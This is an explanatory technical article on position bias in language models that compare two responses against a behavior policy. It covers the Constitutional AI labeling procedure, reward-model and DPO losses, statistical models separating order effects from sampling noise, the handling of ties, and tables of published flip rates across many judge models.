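# Position bias when language models compare responses for policy compliance

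## How a model labels which response better follows a policy

A language model can judge text written by other models. It is given a user's request and two candidate responses, and it names the better one. Developers use these verdicts to test and train models, partly because a model can compare far more pairs than a team of people could read. The model may judge the responses on general quality or against a written policy, which is a document, or sometimes a single principle, stating how an AI assistant should behave. Position bias occurs when the order of the two responses systematically influences the verdict. Any such influence is an error because no behavior policy makes the order relevant.

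A pairwise label records one verdict, including the request, both responses and the judge's choice between them. A response's slot is its place in the judge's prompt, first or second. Saying that a judge "prefers" a response is shorthand for a fact about the judge's output, such as a higher probability on the letter that stands for that response. Reinforcement-learning papers also use "policy" in a separate sense, to mean the model being trained.

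### A rule on medical questions

Suppose a developer's policy says: "On medical questions, give general information, say when to ask a doctor or pharmacist, and do not diagnose the user." A user writes: "I took ibuprofen an hour ago and my back still hurts. Can I take acetaminophen too?" The judge's prompt can show two responses to this question in either order.

| Part of the prompt | First order | Second order |
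|---|---|---|
| Rule | On medical questions, give general information, say when to ask a doctor or pharmacist, and do not diagnose the user. | The same |
| Question | I took ibuprofen an hour ago and my back still hurts. Can I take acetaminophen too? | The same |
| Option (A) | Most adults can take the two together, keeping to the dose on each package. Ask a pharmacist first if you have liver disease, drink heavily or take other medicines. | Most adults can take the two together, keeping to the dose on each package. You have probably strained a muscle, so the pain should pass in a few days. |
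| Option (B) | Most adults can take the two together, keeping to the dose on each package. You have probably strained a muscle, so the pain should pass in a few days. | Most adults can take the two together, keeping to the dose on each package. Ask a pharmacist first if you have liver disease, drink heavily or take other medicines. |
| Last line | The answer is: | The answer is: |

Both responses open with the same sentence, which satisfies the first part of the rule. One, the referring response, then says when the user should ask a professional. The other, the diagnosing response, omits that and guesses at a cause, so it breaks the other two parts. A judge whose output depended only on the rule and the texts would choose (A) when the referring response is listed first and (B) when it is listed second, with equal confidence.

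### The Constitutional AI procedure

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced this way of labeling pairs against written principles in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful outputs, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. In the first stage, a model criticized and rewrote its own answers to provocative prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of responses against the principles.

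For each prompt, the fine-tuned model generated two responses. Bai and colleagues had written 16 principles about harmlessness, many of them close variants, and drew one at random for each comparison, so the judge never weighed them all together. Under one principle, the judge picks the less harmful response, choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They found that varying the principle made the training signal more robust than using the same one throughout.

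A separate model acted as judge, typically one that had only learned to predict text and had no training as an assistant. Its prompt began with several worked examples of the task. Then came the conversation, the chosen principle, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The judge did not have to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its prompt, and the researchers read off the logarithms of the probabilities for the two options. Writing these as $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, normalization turns them into a pair of numbers that add up to one:

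$$p_A = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}}, \qquad p_B = 1 - p_A.$$

Suppose that in the first order of the medical example, the judge puts probability 0.60 on (A), 0.20 on (B), and the remaining 0.20 on other continuations. The log-probabilities are about −0.51 and −1.61, and $p_A$ is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. This is a soft label because it records the choice as a probability, whereas a hard label would record only the winner. If the referring response then got 0.40 in the second order, the winner would have changed with the slot. The share of pairs in which this happens is the flip rate. One remedy is to run both orders and average the results.

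Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. They suspected the reason was calibration, meaning that a response the judge gives a probability of 0.75 is the right choice about three times in four. They found the judge reasonably well calibrated on a set of test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But a well-calibrated judge can still have position bias. For example, a judge might be right 50% of the time when it gives (A) a probability of 0.6, and 70% of the time when it gives (B) a probability of 0.6. If the two cases are equally common, the judge is right 60% of the time overall and appears perfectly calibrated at that probability.

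The final dataset had 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, one for each prompt, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Their method section does not describe having the model compare any pair a second time with the order of the responses swapped.

### From labels to training

The next step is to train a preference model, which most later work calls a reward model. It takes one request and one response and outputs a score. Since the labels only compare responses, the training needs a link between scores and comparisons, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out, the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ for a request $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

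$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of about 1.1 gives 0.75. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward model's scores have meaning only relative to one another.

Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winner of each pair and $y_l$ for the loser, this amounts to minimizing the loss

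$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

For a soft label $p$ on the first response, the corresponding loss weights the two possible outcomes. Writing $\Delta$ for the score gap, it is

$$-\big[\,p\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big],$$

and it reaches its minimum at $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.75 therefore pulls the two scores toward a gap of 1.1 and no further. A hard label has no such resting point: the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

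This arithmetic helps explain why Bai and colleagues clamped some probabilities in their 2022 work, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest edge of it. They had also tried chain-of-thought labeling, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before it answers. The judge was an assistant model trained for helpfulness and prompted to think step by step. Its reasoning usually ended by naming the better option, which made the next letter almost certain, so the probabilities came out near 0 or 1 however close the comparison had been. Without clamping, the assistant trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping to 20–80% improved results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so the researchers chose the narrower range.

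A label of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6, while a label clamped to 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4, so clamping keeps the same winner but greatly shrinks the gap. It cannot restore the information about how close the two responses were, which the written reasoning had removed. A flagrant violation and a near tie both end up at 0.60, although the order of the responses could more easily decide the winner in a near tie. Sampling several chains of reasoning for each pair and averaging the resulting labels would have recovered some gradation, but it would have taken several times as much compute. Bai and colleagues did average five samples when they tested judges' accuracy, which improved it slightly.

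Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that the reward model scores its responses higher. A penalty keeps the assistant close to a reference model, usually the assistant before this stage, because an assistant that drifts too far can exploit flaws in the scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues derive it from the same penalized objective. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability of producing response $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best model $\pi^*$ for a given reward has a known form:

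$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a request, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. Putting what is left into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that uses nothing except the probabilities of the two responses under the two models. Write $s(y)$ for how much more likely the model in training makes a response than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale:

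$$s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss for one pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big),$$

and training minimizes its average over all the pairs.

In the medical example, training on a correct label makes the referring response more likely relative to the diagnosing one, measured against the reference model, and training on a wrong label does the reverse. The standard form of this training takes only a winner and a loser, so verdicts of 0.51 and 0.99 count equally once a developer has rounded them. Neither the reward-model loss nor the DPO loss includes the order in which the judge saw the responses. Unless someone saves that order, a person looking at the training data later cannot tell whether it affected the label.

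### How developers use longer policies now

Many details of training have changed since the 2022 procedure. Learning from preferences is now one part of a larger process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of answering, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The policies have also grown.

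In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behavior it wants. The company says that Claude uses this constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Claude therefore still compares responses against a policy, but the company doesn't say in the announcement how many responses Claude ranks at once or in what order they appear. In late November 2026, Anthropic's web page *Claude's Constitution* still described the document's role in training as crucial. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution, said in a talk given in a personal capacity that such documents can serve as instructions to a model but are more important for creating and grading training data.

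Preference labels are only one way to train a model to follow a document. Researchers at Anthropic have also trained a base model on synthetic documents, including fiction and texts about who Claude is. OpenAI publishes a comparable policy, the Model Spec, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that no single method teaches everything in the policy. Many of the Model Spec's rules come with a pair of sample responses, one compliant and one not. For a request to help plan a tobacco company, the compliant response sets out a business plan, while the other opens with ethical questions. The policy's writers have in effect supplied a pairwise label for each pair.

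In published examples, models apply the Model Spec either by ranking several responses or by grading one at a time. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a reasoning model ranked four responses to each prompt according to the Spec, so that researchers could compare its rankings with those of about 1,000 people. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) had a model grade each response separately. The grader receives the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric on the point being tested, and gives a score from 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe take the median of five scores and count 6 or 7 as compliant. Because the grader receives only one response at a time, the order of responses cannot affect the score.

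Academic work mixes these designs. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), GPT-5.2 ranked all the candidate responses to a question under one clause at a time of a 75-clause constitution. The researchers collected five rankings per question, shuffled the responses each time to reduce position bias, broke the rankings into pairwise wins and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of how the language of an answer affects judges, still uses the plain two-way prompt. The prompt allows only "1" or "2" as a reply, and the researchers recorded the log-probabilities much as Bai and colleagues had.

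When a policy is long, the verdict on which response follows it better depends partly on the judge. OpenAI's ranker agreed with the survey participants about 80% of the time, but the company cautioned that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same principles in two ways, by a model's judgment and by a majority vote. The two methods agreed on 73% of verdicts, and on 78% after the researchers refined the principles.

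## What counts as an order effect

The flip rate counts how often the winner changes when two responses swap places. It is not enough on its own to measure position bias, because order can influence a verdict without changing the winner, and the winner can change for other reasons. One such reason is sampling noise, the variation between verdicts when the judge receives exactly the same prompt again. A second measure, the net slot preference, is how far the first slot's share of all wins, counted over both orders, is from one half.

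*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists other names researchers use, including "position consistency" for how often a judge picks the same response after the responses swap places, "conflict rate" for how often it does not, and "preference fairness" for how far it favors one position.

### A model of content and order

Take two responses, A and B. These letters belong to the responses and stay with them when they trade places, unlike the option letters (A) and (B) in the judge's prompt. Let $d$ be the content margin, meaning how strongly the judge's output favors A because of what the responses contain. Let $b$ be the advantage of the first slot. Both are in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. With $\sigma$ the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model,

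$$P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A first}) = \sigma(d+b), \qquad P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A second}) = \sigma(d-b).$$

A positive $b$ favors the first response, and a negative $b$ favors the second. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) trace the formula to 1977 work by Davidson and Beaver and give each judge its own $b$. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) contains a similar formula, which ordinary logistic regression software can fit.

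In the medical example, the referring response had a probability of 0.75 in the first slot and 0.40 in the second. The log-odds are 1.10 and −0.41. Half their sum is $d = 0.35$, and half their difference is $b = 0.75$. Without the slot advantage, the response would have had a probability of $\sigma(0.35)$, or 0.59. In the next table, $b$ stays at 0.75 and only the content margin changes.

| Content margin $d$ | A wins when first | A wins when second | Difference | More probable winner |
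|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equally good) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | Changes with order |
| 0.35 (medical example) | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Changes with order |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.29 | A in both orders |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.16 | A in both orders |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | A in both orders |

If the judge always reports its more probable option, the winner changes exactly when $|d| < |b|$. If the diagnosing response also told the user to triple the dose, the margin would be large, and the same slot advantage would move the probability by a few points without changing the winner. The flip rate therefore depends partly on the pairs. A test set full of near ties produces more flips than a set of flagrant violations, even with the same judge and the same $b$.

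The model gives a judge the same $b$ for every pair, but a real judge could favor the first slot on some kinds of request and the second on others. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single slot term but adds terms for response length and for whether a response comes from the judge's own model family. It also multiplies the content margin by a number for each judge's sensitivity to quality. It measures slot preference as the difference between a response's chances in the first and second slots when the two responses are equally good, as in the table's first row. This difference equals $\tanh(b/2)$ and runs from −1 to 1, twice the range of the net slot preference.

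Showing a pair in only one order cannot separate the margin $d$ from the order effect $b$. If the model picks the response in the first slot with probability 0.75, the margin could be 1.10 with no order effect, or 0.35 with $b = 0.75$, or the two responses could be equally good with $b = 1.10$. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) makes the same point about studies that show each pair in a single order.

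The second order supplies the missing equation, and Cai and colleagues prove that a loop of comparisons can supply it too. Suppose a judge compares A with B, then B with C, then C with A, with the response named first always in the first slot. If every response has one underlying score and each margin is the difference between two scores, adding the three log-odds cancels the margins and leaves $3b$. Leaderboards contain many such loops because they compare the same models repeatedly. The 2022 Constitutional AI dataset had one comparison per prompt and therefore no loops, so only a second judgment in the other order could have separated the margin from $b$ for a given pair.

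### Counting flips and their direction

Suppose a developer runs 100 pairs through a judge in both orders and gets 200 verdicts.

| Result across the two orders | Pairs | Wins for the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| The same response wins twice | 78 | 78 |
| The first slot wins twice | 14 | 28 |
| The second slot wins twice | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 106 of 200 |

The winner changes in 14 + 8 of the 100 pairs, so the flip rate is 22%. The first slot wins 106 of 200 comparisons, or 0.53, so the net slot preference is only 0.03 above an even split. A pair with a stable winner adds one win to each slot and cancels out, so the net preference can also be calculated as $(14-8)/200 = 0.03$.

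If the split were 11 and 11, the flip rate would still be 22%, but the net slot preference would be zero. The developer would see no lean toward either slot in the totals, although 22 of the 100 labels depended on which of the two runs went into the dataset. However, the net slot preference can never exceed half the flip rate, or 0.11 here.

A 14 to 8 split is also weak evidence of a lean, because 22 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time.

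Denney and DiGiuseppe found a similar contrast in comparisons from political science. In two studies, the flip rates were almost the same, 8.8% and 8.5%, but the slot bias was −0.036 in one and 0.003 in the other, a difference that can't be seen from the flip rates alone.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reported both parts in an early test. They sampled two similar answers to each question from GPT-3.5, so most pairs were probably near ties. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, favored the first slot on 30% and favored the second on 5%, for a flip rate of 35% and a net slot preference of 0.125. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is at the far end of the range. In the data that Liu and colleagues analyze in *OSCAR*, it picked the first response in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs, so almost every winner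 flips and the net slot preference is close to its maximum of 0.5.

Swapping two responses usually changes which label each one carries. If the first response is always "Assistant A", a preference for that name looks the same as a preference for the first position. Zheng and colleagues checked this by renaming the assistants. With the default names, Claude-v1 favored the first position on 75% of pairs and never favored the second. After the renaming, it favored the first on 11% and the second on 29%, so much of the apparent position bias had come from the name.

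A developer who randomizes the order can estimate the net slot preference without judging any pair twice, because the first slot should win half the time if the judge has no such preference. The developer needs a record of the order, which is lost if every winner is relabeled "A" before the data is saved. Even with the record, the developer can't tell from single judgments which pairs would have flipped in the opposite order.

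### Separating order from sampling noise

Some flips have nothing to do with order. A judge that writes out its verdict usually samples it, so an option with a probability of 0.75 wins about three runs in four. Take the medical pair again, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.40. If the judge samples one verdict in each order, the winners differ with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.55.$$

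Two runs in the same order also disagree 37.5% of the time when the referring response is first and 48% when it is second, or about 43% on average. Most of the 55% disagreement between orders would therefore have occurred without any swap. If the judge instead reported its more probable option every time, its verdict would change on every swap and never on a rerun, even though the slot advantage would be the same.

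Repeated runs in each order make it possible to subtract the noise. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for A's chances of winning when first and when second. Disagreement between the orders, minus the average disagreement within each order, is

$$\big[p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)\big]-\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]=(p_1-p_2)^2.$$

For the medical pair, that is 0.55 − 0.43 = 0.12, or about $0.35^2$. Because $p_1-p_2$ is squared, a modest order effect adds very little to the flip rate. The net slot preference for a pair is $(p_1-p_2)/2$. Sampling noise makes estimates of this preference less precise but does not bias them.

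A judge with no position bias could produce the 11-to-11 example. If the judge gave the better response a probability of 0.874 in every pair regardless of order, sampled verdicts would flip in 22% of the pairs (2 × 0.874 × 0.126). On average, half of those flips would favor each slot. Order effects that offset each other across different pairs could produce the same totals, and one run in each order would not be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

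Establishing an order effect on a single pair takes many repeats. With 10 runs in each order, the medical pair's difference of 0.35 is only 1.7 times its standard error, and with 50 runs it is 3.8 times. Two runs in each order are enough to estimate the average excess over a large dataset, because the errors on individual pairs average out.

Repeats are still needed at temperature zero, because verdicts can change between identical runs. Temperature controls the randomness of sampling, and at zero a model should always choose its most probable next token, or piece of text. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four judges at this setting, each fixed at one version and served through the same cloud platform. Across ten identical runs, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. Ayyagari suspects that rounding in batched calculations and differences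 in how the platform routes requests caused the flips, but did not test this.

Ayyagari also reran a judge in each order separately and found nearly equal flip rates between runs, 2.86% and 2.89%. The noise was therefore about the same in both orders, but order could still have affected the judge's choices. A judge that picked the first slot 90% of the time between equally good responses would also be equally noisy in both orders. The same model won overall in both orders, which is more relevant than the flip rates. However, the two models differed widely in strength, and Ayyagari does not rule out a position effect on near ties.

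A model can give highly repeatable verdicts and still favor one slot. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest agreement of 0.992 and a net slot preference of 0.192. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that identical requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time. Noise of that size would account for only a small part of flip rates between 8% and 9%.

Studies of other kinds of sensitivity already subtract a baseline measured by repeating the same prompt. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests how judges that apply written safety policies respond to changes in a policy's wording or strictness. As a control, the researchers ran each prompt three times at temperature zero and measured the disagreement among the verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested rewordings of the judge's instructions. They gave each judge the original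 and the reworded prompt twice each, then subtracted the judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across wordings.

Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that this correction can mislead when a judge is very noisy. Its verdicts already differ between repeats, so agreement can't fall much further, and the measured effect shrinks toward zero. They do not interpret results where repeats agree less than 90% of the time. The same caution applies to order effects, because noise that pulls both $p_1$ and $p_2$ toward one half narrows the difference between them.

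### A repeated-trial study with shuffled order

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges 50 times each on 29 tasks. For each task, the judge compared an answer from GPT-4o-mini with one from GPT-4o, deliberately chosen to be closely matched, and could call a tie. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, which Yagubyan interprets as how unreliable the judges are when they repeat an identical evaluation.

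Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers across trials, so the prompts were not identical, and the 13.6% flip rate mixes order effects with sampling noise. A judge that always chose the first slot would split its 50 verdicts on a task roughly 25 to 25 between the two answers, and so would a judge that ignored order and guessed. Noise could explain the whole figure, but a judge with no noise could also produce it if order alone decided about 27% of the tasks, each with a flip rate near 50%, and had no effect on the rest. Sorting each task's trials by order would give about 25 runs per order and largely separate order effects from noise, but the published counts combine the two orders.

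Yagubyan's flip rate also differs from the one in the 100-pair example. It is the share of trials that fall outside the most common verdict for a task, whereas a swap test compares two verdicts. Yagubyan concludes that about one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun. But two trials can disagree when either one is in the minority, so the chance of disagreement is higher than the flip rate. GPT-4o-mini's task-by-task flip rates average 13.3%, and they imply that two randomly chosen trials would disagree at least 18% of the time.

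The study's figure for position bias has a further problem. For GPT-4o-mini, "A" won the majority on 21 of 29 tasks, or 72%, and Yagubyan presents this as a preference for the first slot. In one place "A" denotes the answer in the first slot, and in another it denotes GPT-4o-mini's answer. The choice matters a great deal:

- If "A" is a slot, the 72% does measure position bias. But a judge that consistently preferred one answer would then alternate between "A" and "B" as the order changed, and its flip rate would be near 50%. The 13.6% would not measure instability.
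- If "A" is an answer, the 13.6% does measure instability from order and noise together. But the 72% then reflects a preference for GPT-4o-mini's answers, and a constant slot advantage would mostly average out over the random orders.

The task-by-task results favor the second reading. On six tasks, both judges had a flip rate of zero and chose the same letter as each other, "A" on five tasks and "B" on the sixth. If the letters stood for slots, both judges must have picked the first slot in all 50 trials of each of those five tasks and the second slot in all 50 trials of the sixth. It is much more likely that they agreed on the better answer. Yagubyan acknowledges in the limitations section that a preference for answers from the judge's own model family could explain part of the 72%.

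On this reading, a flip rate of zero means that neither order nor noise changed the winner of that task, because fifty random orderings almost certainly include both orders. The task-by-task results contain 11 such tasks for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini, although the study's summary gives 8 and 10.

Yagubyan then ran ten trials per task at temperature zero. The mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to variation in OpenAI's servers. If the order of the responses still varied between trials, position bias could also explain them. On one task, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50%, about what random ordering would produce if the verdict depended entirely on position.

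### Ties and the chance level

GPT-4.1-mini's highest flip rate in the main experiment was 56%, on a reasoning task where its most common verdict was a tie. Yagubyan describes this as worse than a fair 50/50 split, but a judge that picked at random among the three possible verdicts would have a flip rate of up to about 67%.

Ties also affect how often two judges would agree by chance. Zheng and colleagues put this at 50% when they excluded ties and 33% when they included them. The 33% figure fits a judge that uses all three verdicts equally often, which few judges do. Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, points out that when ties are possible, the chance level of consistency after a swap depends on how often each judge uses each verdict.

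To see why, imagine a judge that ignores the responses. It picks the first slot with probability $w_1$, picks the second with probability $w_2$, and calls a tie with probability $t$. After a swap, the same response wins both times only if the judge picks opposite slots. Counting two ties as agreement, the chance level is

$$2w_1w_2+t^2.$$

If the judge favors neither slot, this becomes $(1-t)^2/2+t^2$.

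| Share of ties | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 66% |

As a judge calls more ties, the rate at which its verdicts in the two orders agree by chance falls at first, because a tie in one order rarely coincides with a tie in the other, and then rises as ties become common. A judge that always called a tie would be consistent but would supply no preferences. A slot preference also lowers chance agreement. With no ties, a judge that randomly picked the first slot 70% of the time would choose the same response in both orders for 42% of pairs, compared with 50% for a judge with no slot preference.

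In Kassis's comparisons of advice on software engineering tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra Pro was consistent on 72% of pairs and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 32%, so DeepSeek's verdict changed on most pairs. Whether it did worse than chance depends on how often it called ties and how evenly it chose between the two slots.

Ties also complicate the definition of a flip, because a judge might prefer A in one order and call a tie in the other, which removes the preference without reversing it. Zheng and colleagues count such a pair as inconsistent and record it as a tie. To calculate the net slot preference, one can count each tie as half a win for each slot, as Liu and colleagues do in *OSCAR*. A judge that picks the first slot in one order and calls a tie in the other then gives that slot 1.5 of two possible wins. Older statistical models instead give ties their own parameter.

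## How often verdicts flip

Published flip rates range from 2% to more than 80%, and the choice of judge explains only part of that variation. GPT-4 alone has had flip rates from 5% to 46%, depending on which responses it compared. Researchers also use different tests, and a judge allowed to call a tie can appear to have almost no position bias on one test but flip often on another. In all of these tests, the judge had to choose the better or the correct response and was not given a written policy.

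### Early measurements

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts in areas such as writing, math and coding. The table gives the full results with the assistants' default names and with new ones.

| Judge | Names | Same verdict in both orders | Favors first slot | Favors second slot | Net slot preference |
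|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Default | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.38 toward first |
| Claude-v1 | Renamed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% | 0.09 toward second |
| GPT-3.5 | Default | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 0.24 toward first |
| GPT-3.5 | Renamed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% | 0.16 toward first |
| GPT-4 | Default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.13 toward first |
| GPT-4 | Renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% | 0.12 toward first |

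The last column counts each pair where the judge favored one slot as two wins for that slot, so it is too high wherever a judge called a tie in one order. Renaming the assistants hardly changed GPT-4's results, so its preference for one slot did not depend on the names, whereas much of Claude-v1's did.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, used 80 questions to compare Vicuna-13B, an early open model, with either ChatGPT or Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model. A judge model scored both answers from 1 to 10 in a single prompt, with an instruction not to let their order affect its judgment.

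| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Flip rate | Net slot preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% | 0.14 toward first |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% | 0 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 0.40 toward second |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% | 0.26 toward second |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions when its answer came second and on 2 when it came first. A test using only one order could have shown a clear win for either model, depending on the order chosen. The net slot preference here is half the difference between Vicuna's two win rates. This figure is exact if ties were equally common in both orders.

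Models that labeled training data showed order effects too. On pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, the largest of three versions of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same slot in both orders 18% of the time. The middle version did so 21% of the time and the smallest 56%. When the largest version flipped, it favored the first slot in 94% of cases, which gives a net slot preference of

$$0.18 \times \frac{0.94-0.06}{2} \approx 0.08.$$

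The two smaller versions favored the second slot in 91% and 99% of their flips. Their net preferences were about 0.09 and 0.27, so the largest and middle versions had preferences of similar size in opposite directions.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges on a wider range of responses. Each MT-Bench pair compared a response from one of 30 models with one from Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flipped on 18% of these pairs, GPT-4o on 24% and Claude 3 Haiku on 43%. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks where the judge could also call a tie, Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 11% of pairs and Claude 3 Haiku on 77%. As a control, Shi and colleagues ran a sample of prompts three times each at temperature 1. GPT-4o almost always repeated its verdict, so sampling noise can't explain its 24% flip rate.

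Three of these studies used GPT-4 as a judge. Its verdict flipped on 5% of pairs when Vicuna faced the much weaker Alpaca, 18% when Vicuna faced a mix of 30 models, 35% when both answers came from GPT-3.5, and 46% when Vicuna faced ChatGPT. The prompts differed between studies, and the versions of GPT-4 may have too. But Wang and colleagues kept the judge, the questions and the prompt the same, and changing Vicuna's opponent from ChatGPT to Alpaca cut the rate from 46% to 5%.

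### Twenty-one judges on the same pairs

Comparing judges fairly requires giving them the same pairs and the same prompt. *Reliability without Validity* did this for 21 judges from nine providers, including models released as late as March 2026. It collected about 541,000 judgments at temperature zero over five weeks in March and April 2026. It measured slot preference for every judge on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons that people had also judged. For 17 of the judges, it also measured flip rates on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs whose labels reflect objective correctness.

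In the table, "rerun" is how often two runs of the same prompt disagreed, and "swap" is the flip rate.

| Judge | Net slot preference, MT-Bench | MT-Bench rerun | MT-Bench swap | JudgeBench rerun | JudgeBench swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 5.4% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 8.5% |
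| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 6.8% | 11.4% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.037 | 5.3% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 8.3% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 4.0% | 7.4% | 5.9% | 14.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 11.2% | 18.1% | 12.2% | 15.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 6.5% | 12.3% | 9.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 4.5% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.4% | 8.8% | 12.2% | 18.8% |
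| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 11.1% | 13.7% | 13.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 1.2% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5 | 0.052 | 6.6% | 9.6% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 4.6% | 7.7% | 10.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.8% | 18.9% | 2.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 4.1% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 38.0% |

The rerun figures are one minus the study's test-retest scores. A caption describes those scores as chance-corrected, but they are consistent with plain agreement between runs. For example, single runs of Claude Opus 4.6 matched the majority verdict 97.9% of the time on MT-Bench. With three runs per pair, this implies that two runs disagree about 4.2% of the time, which matches the figure in the table.

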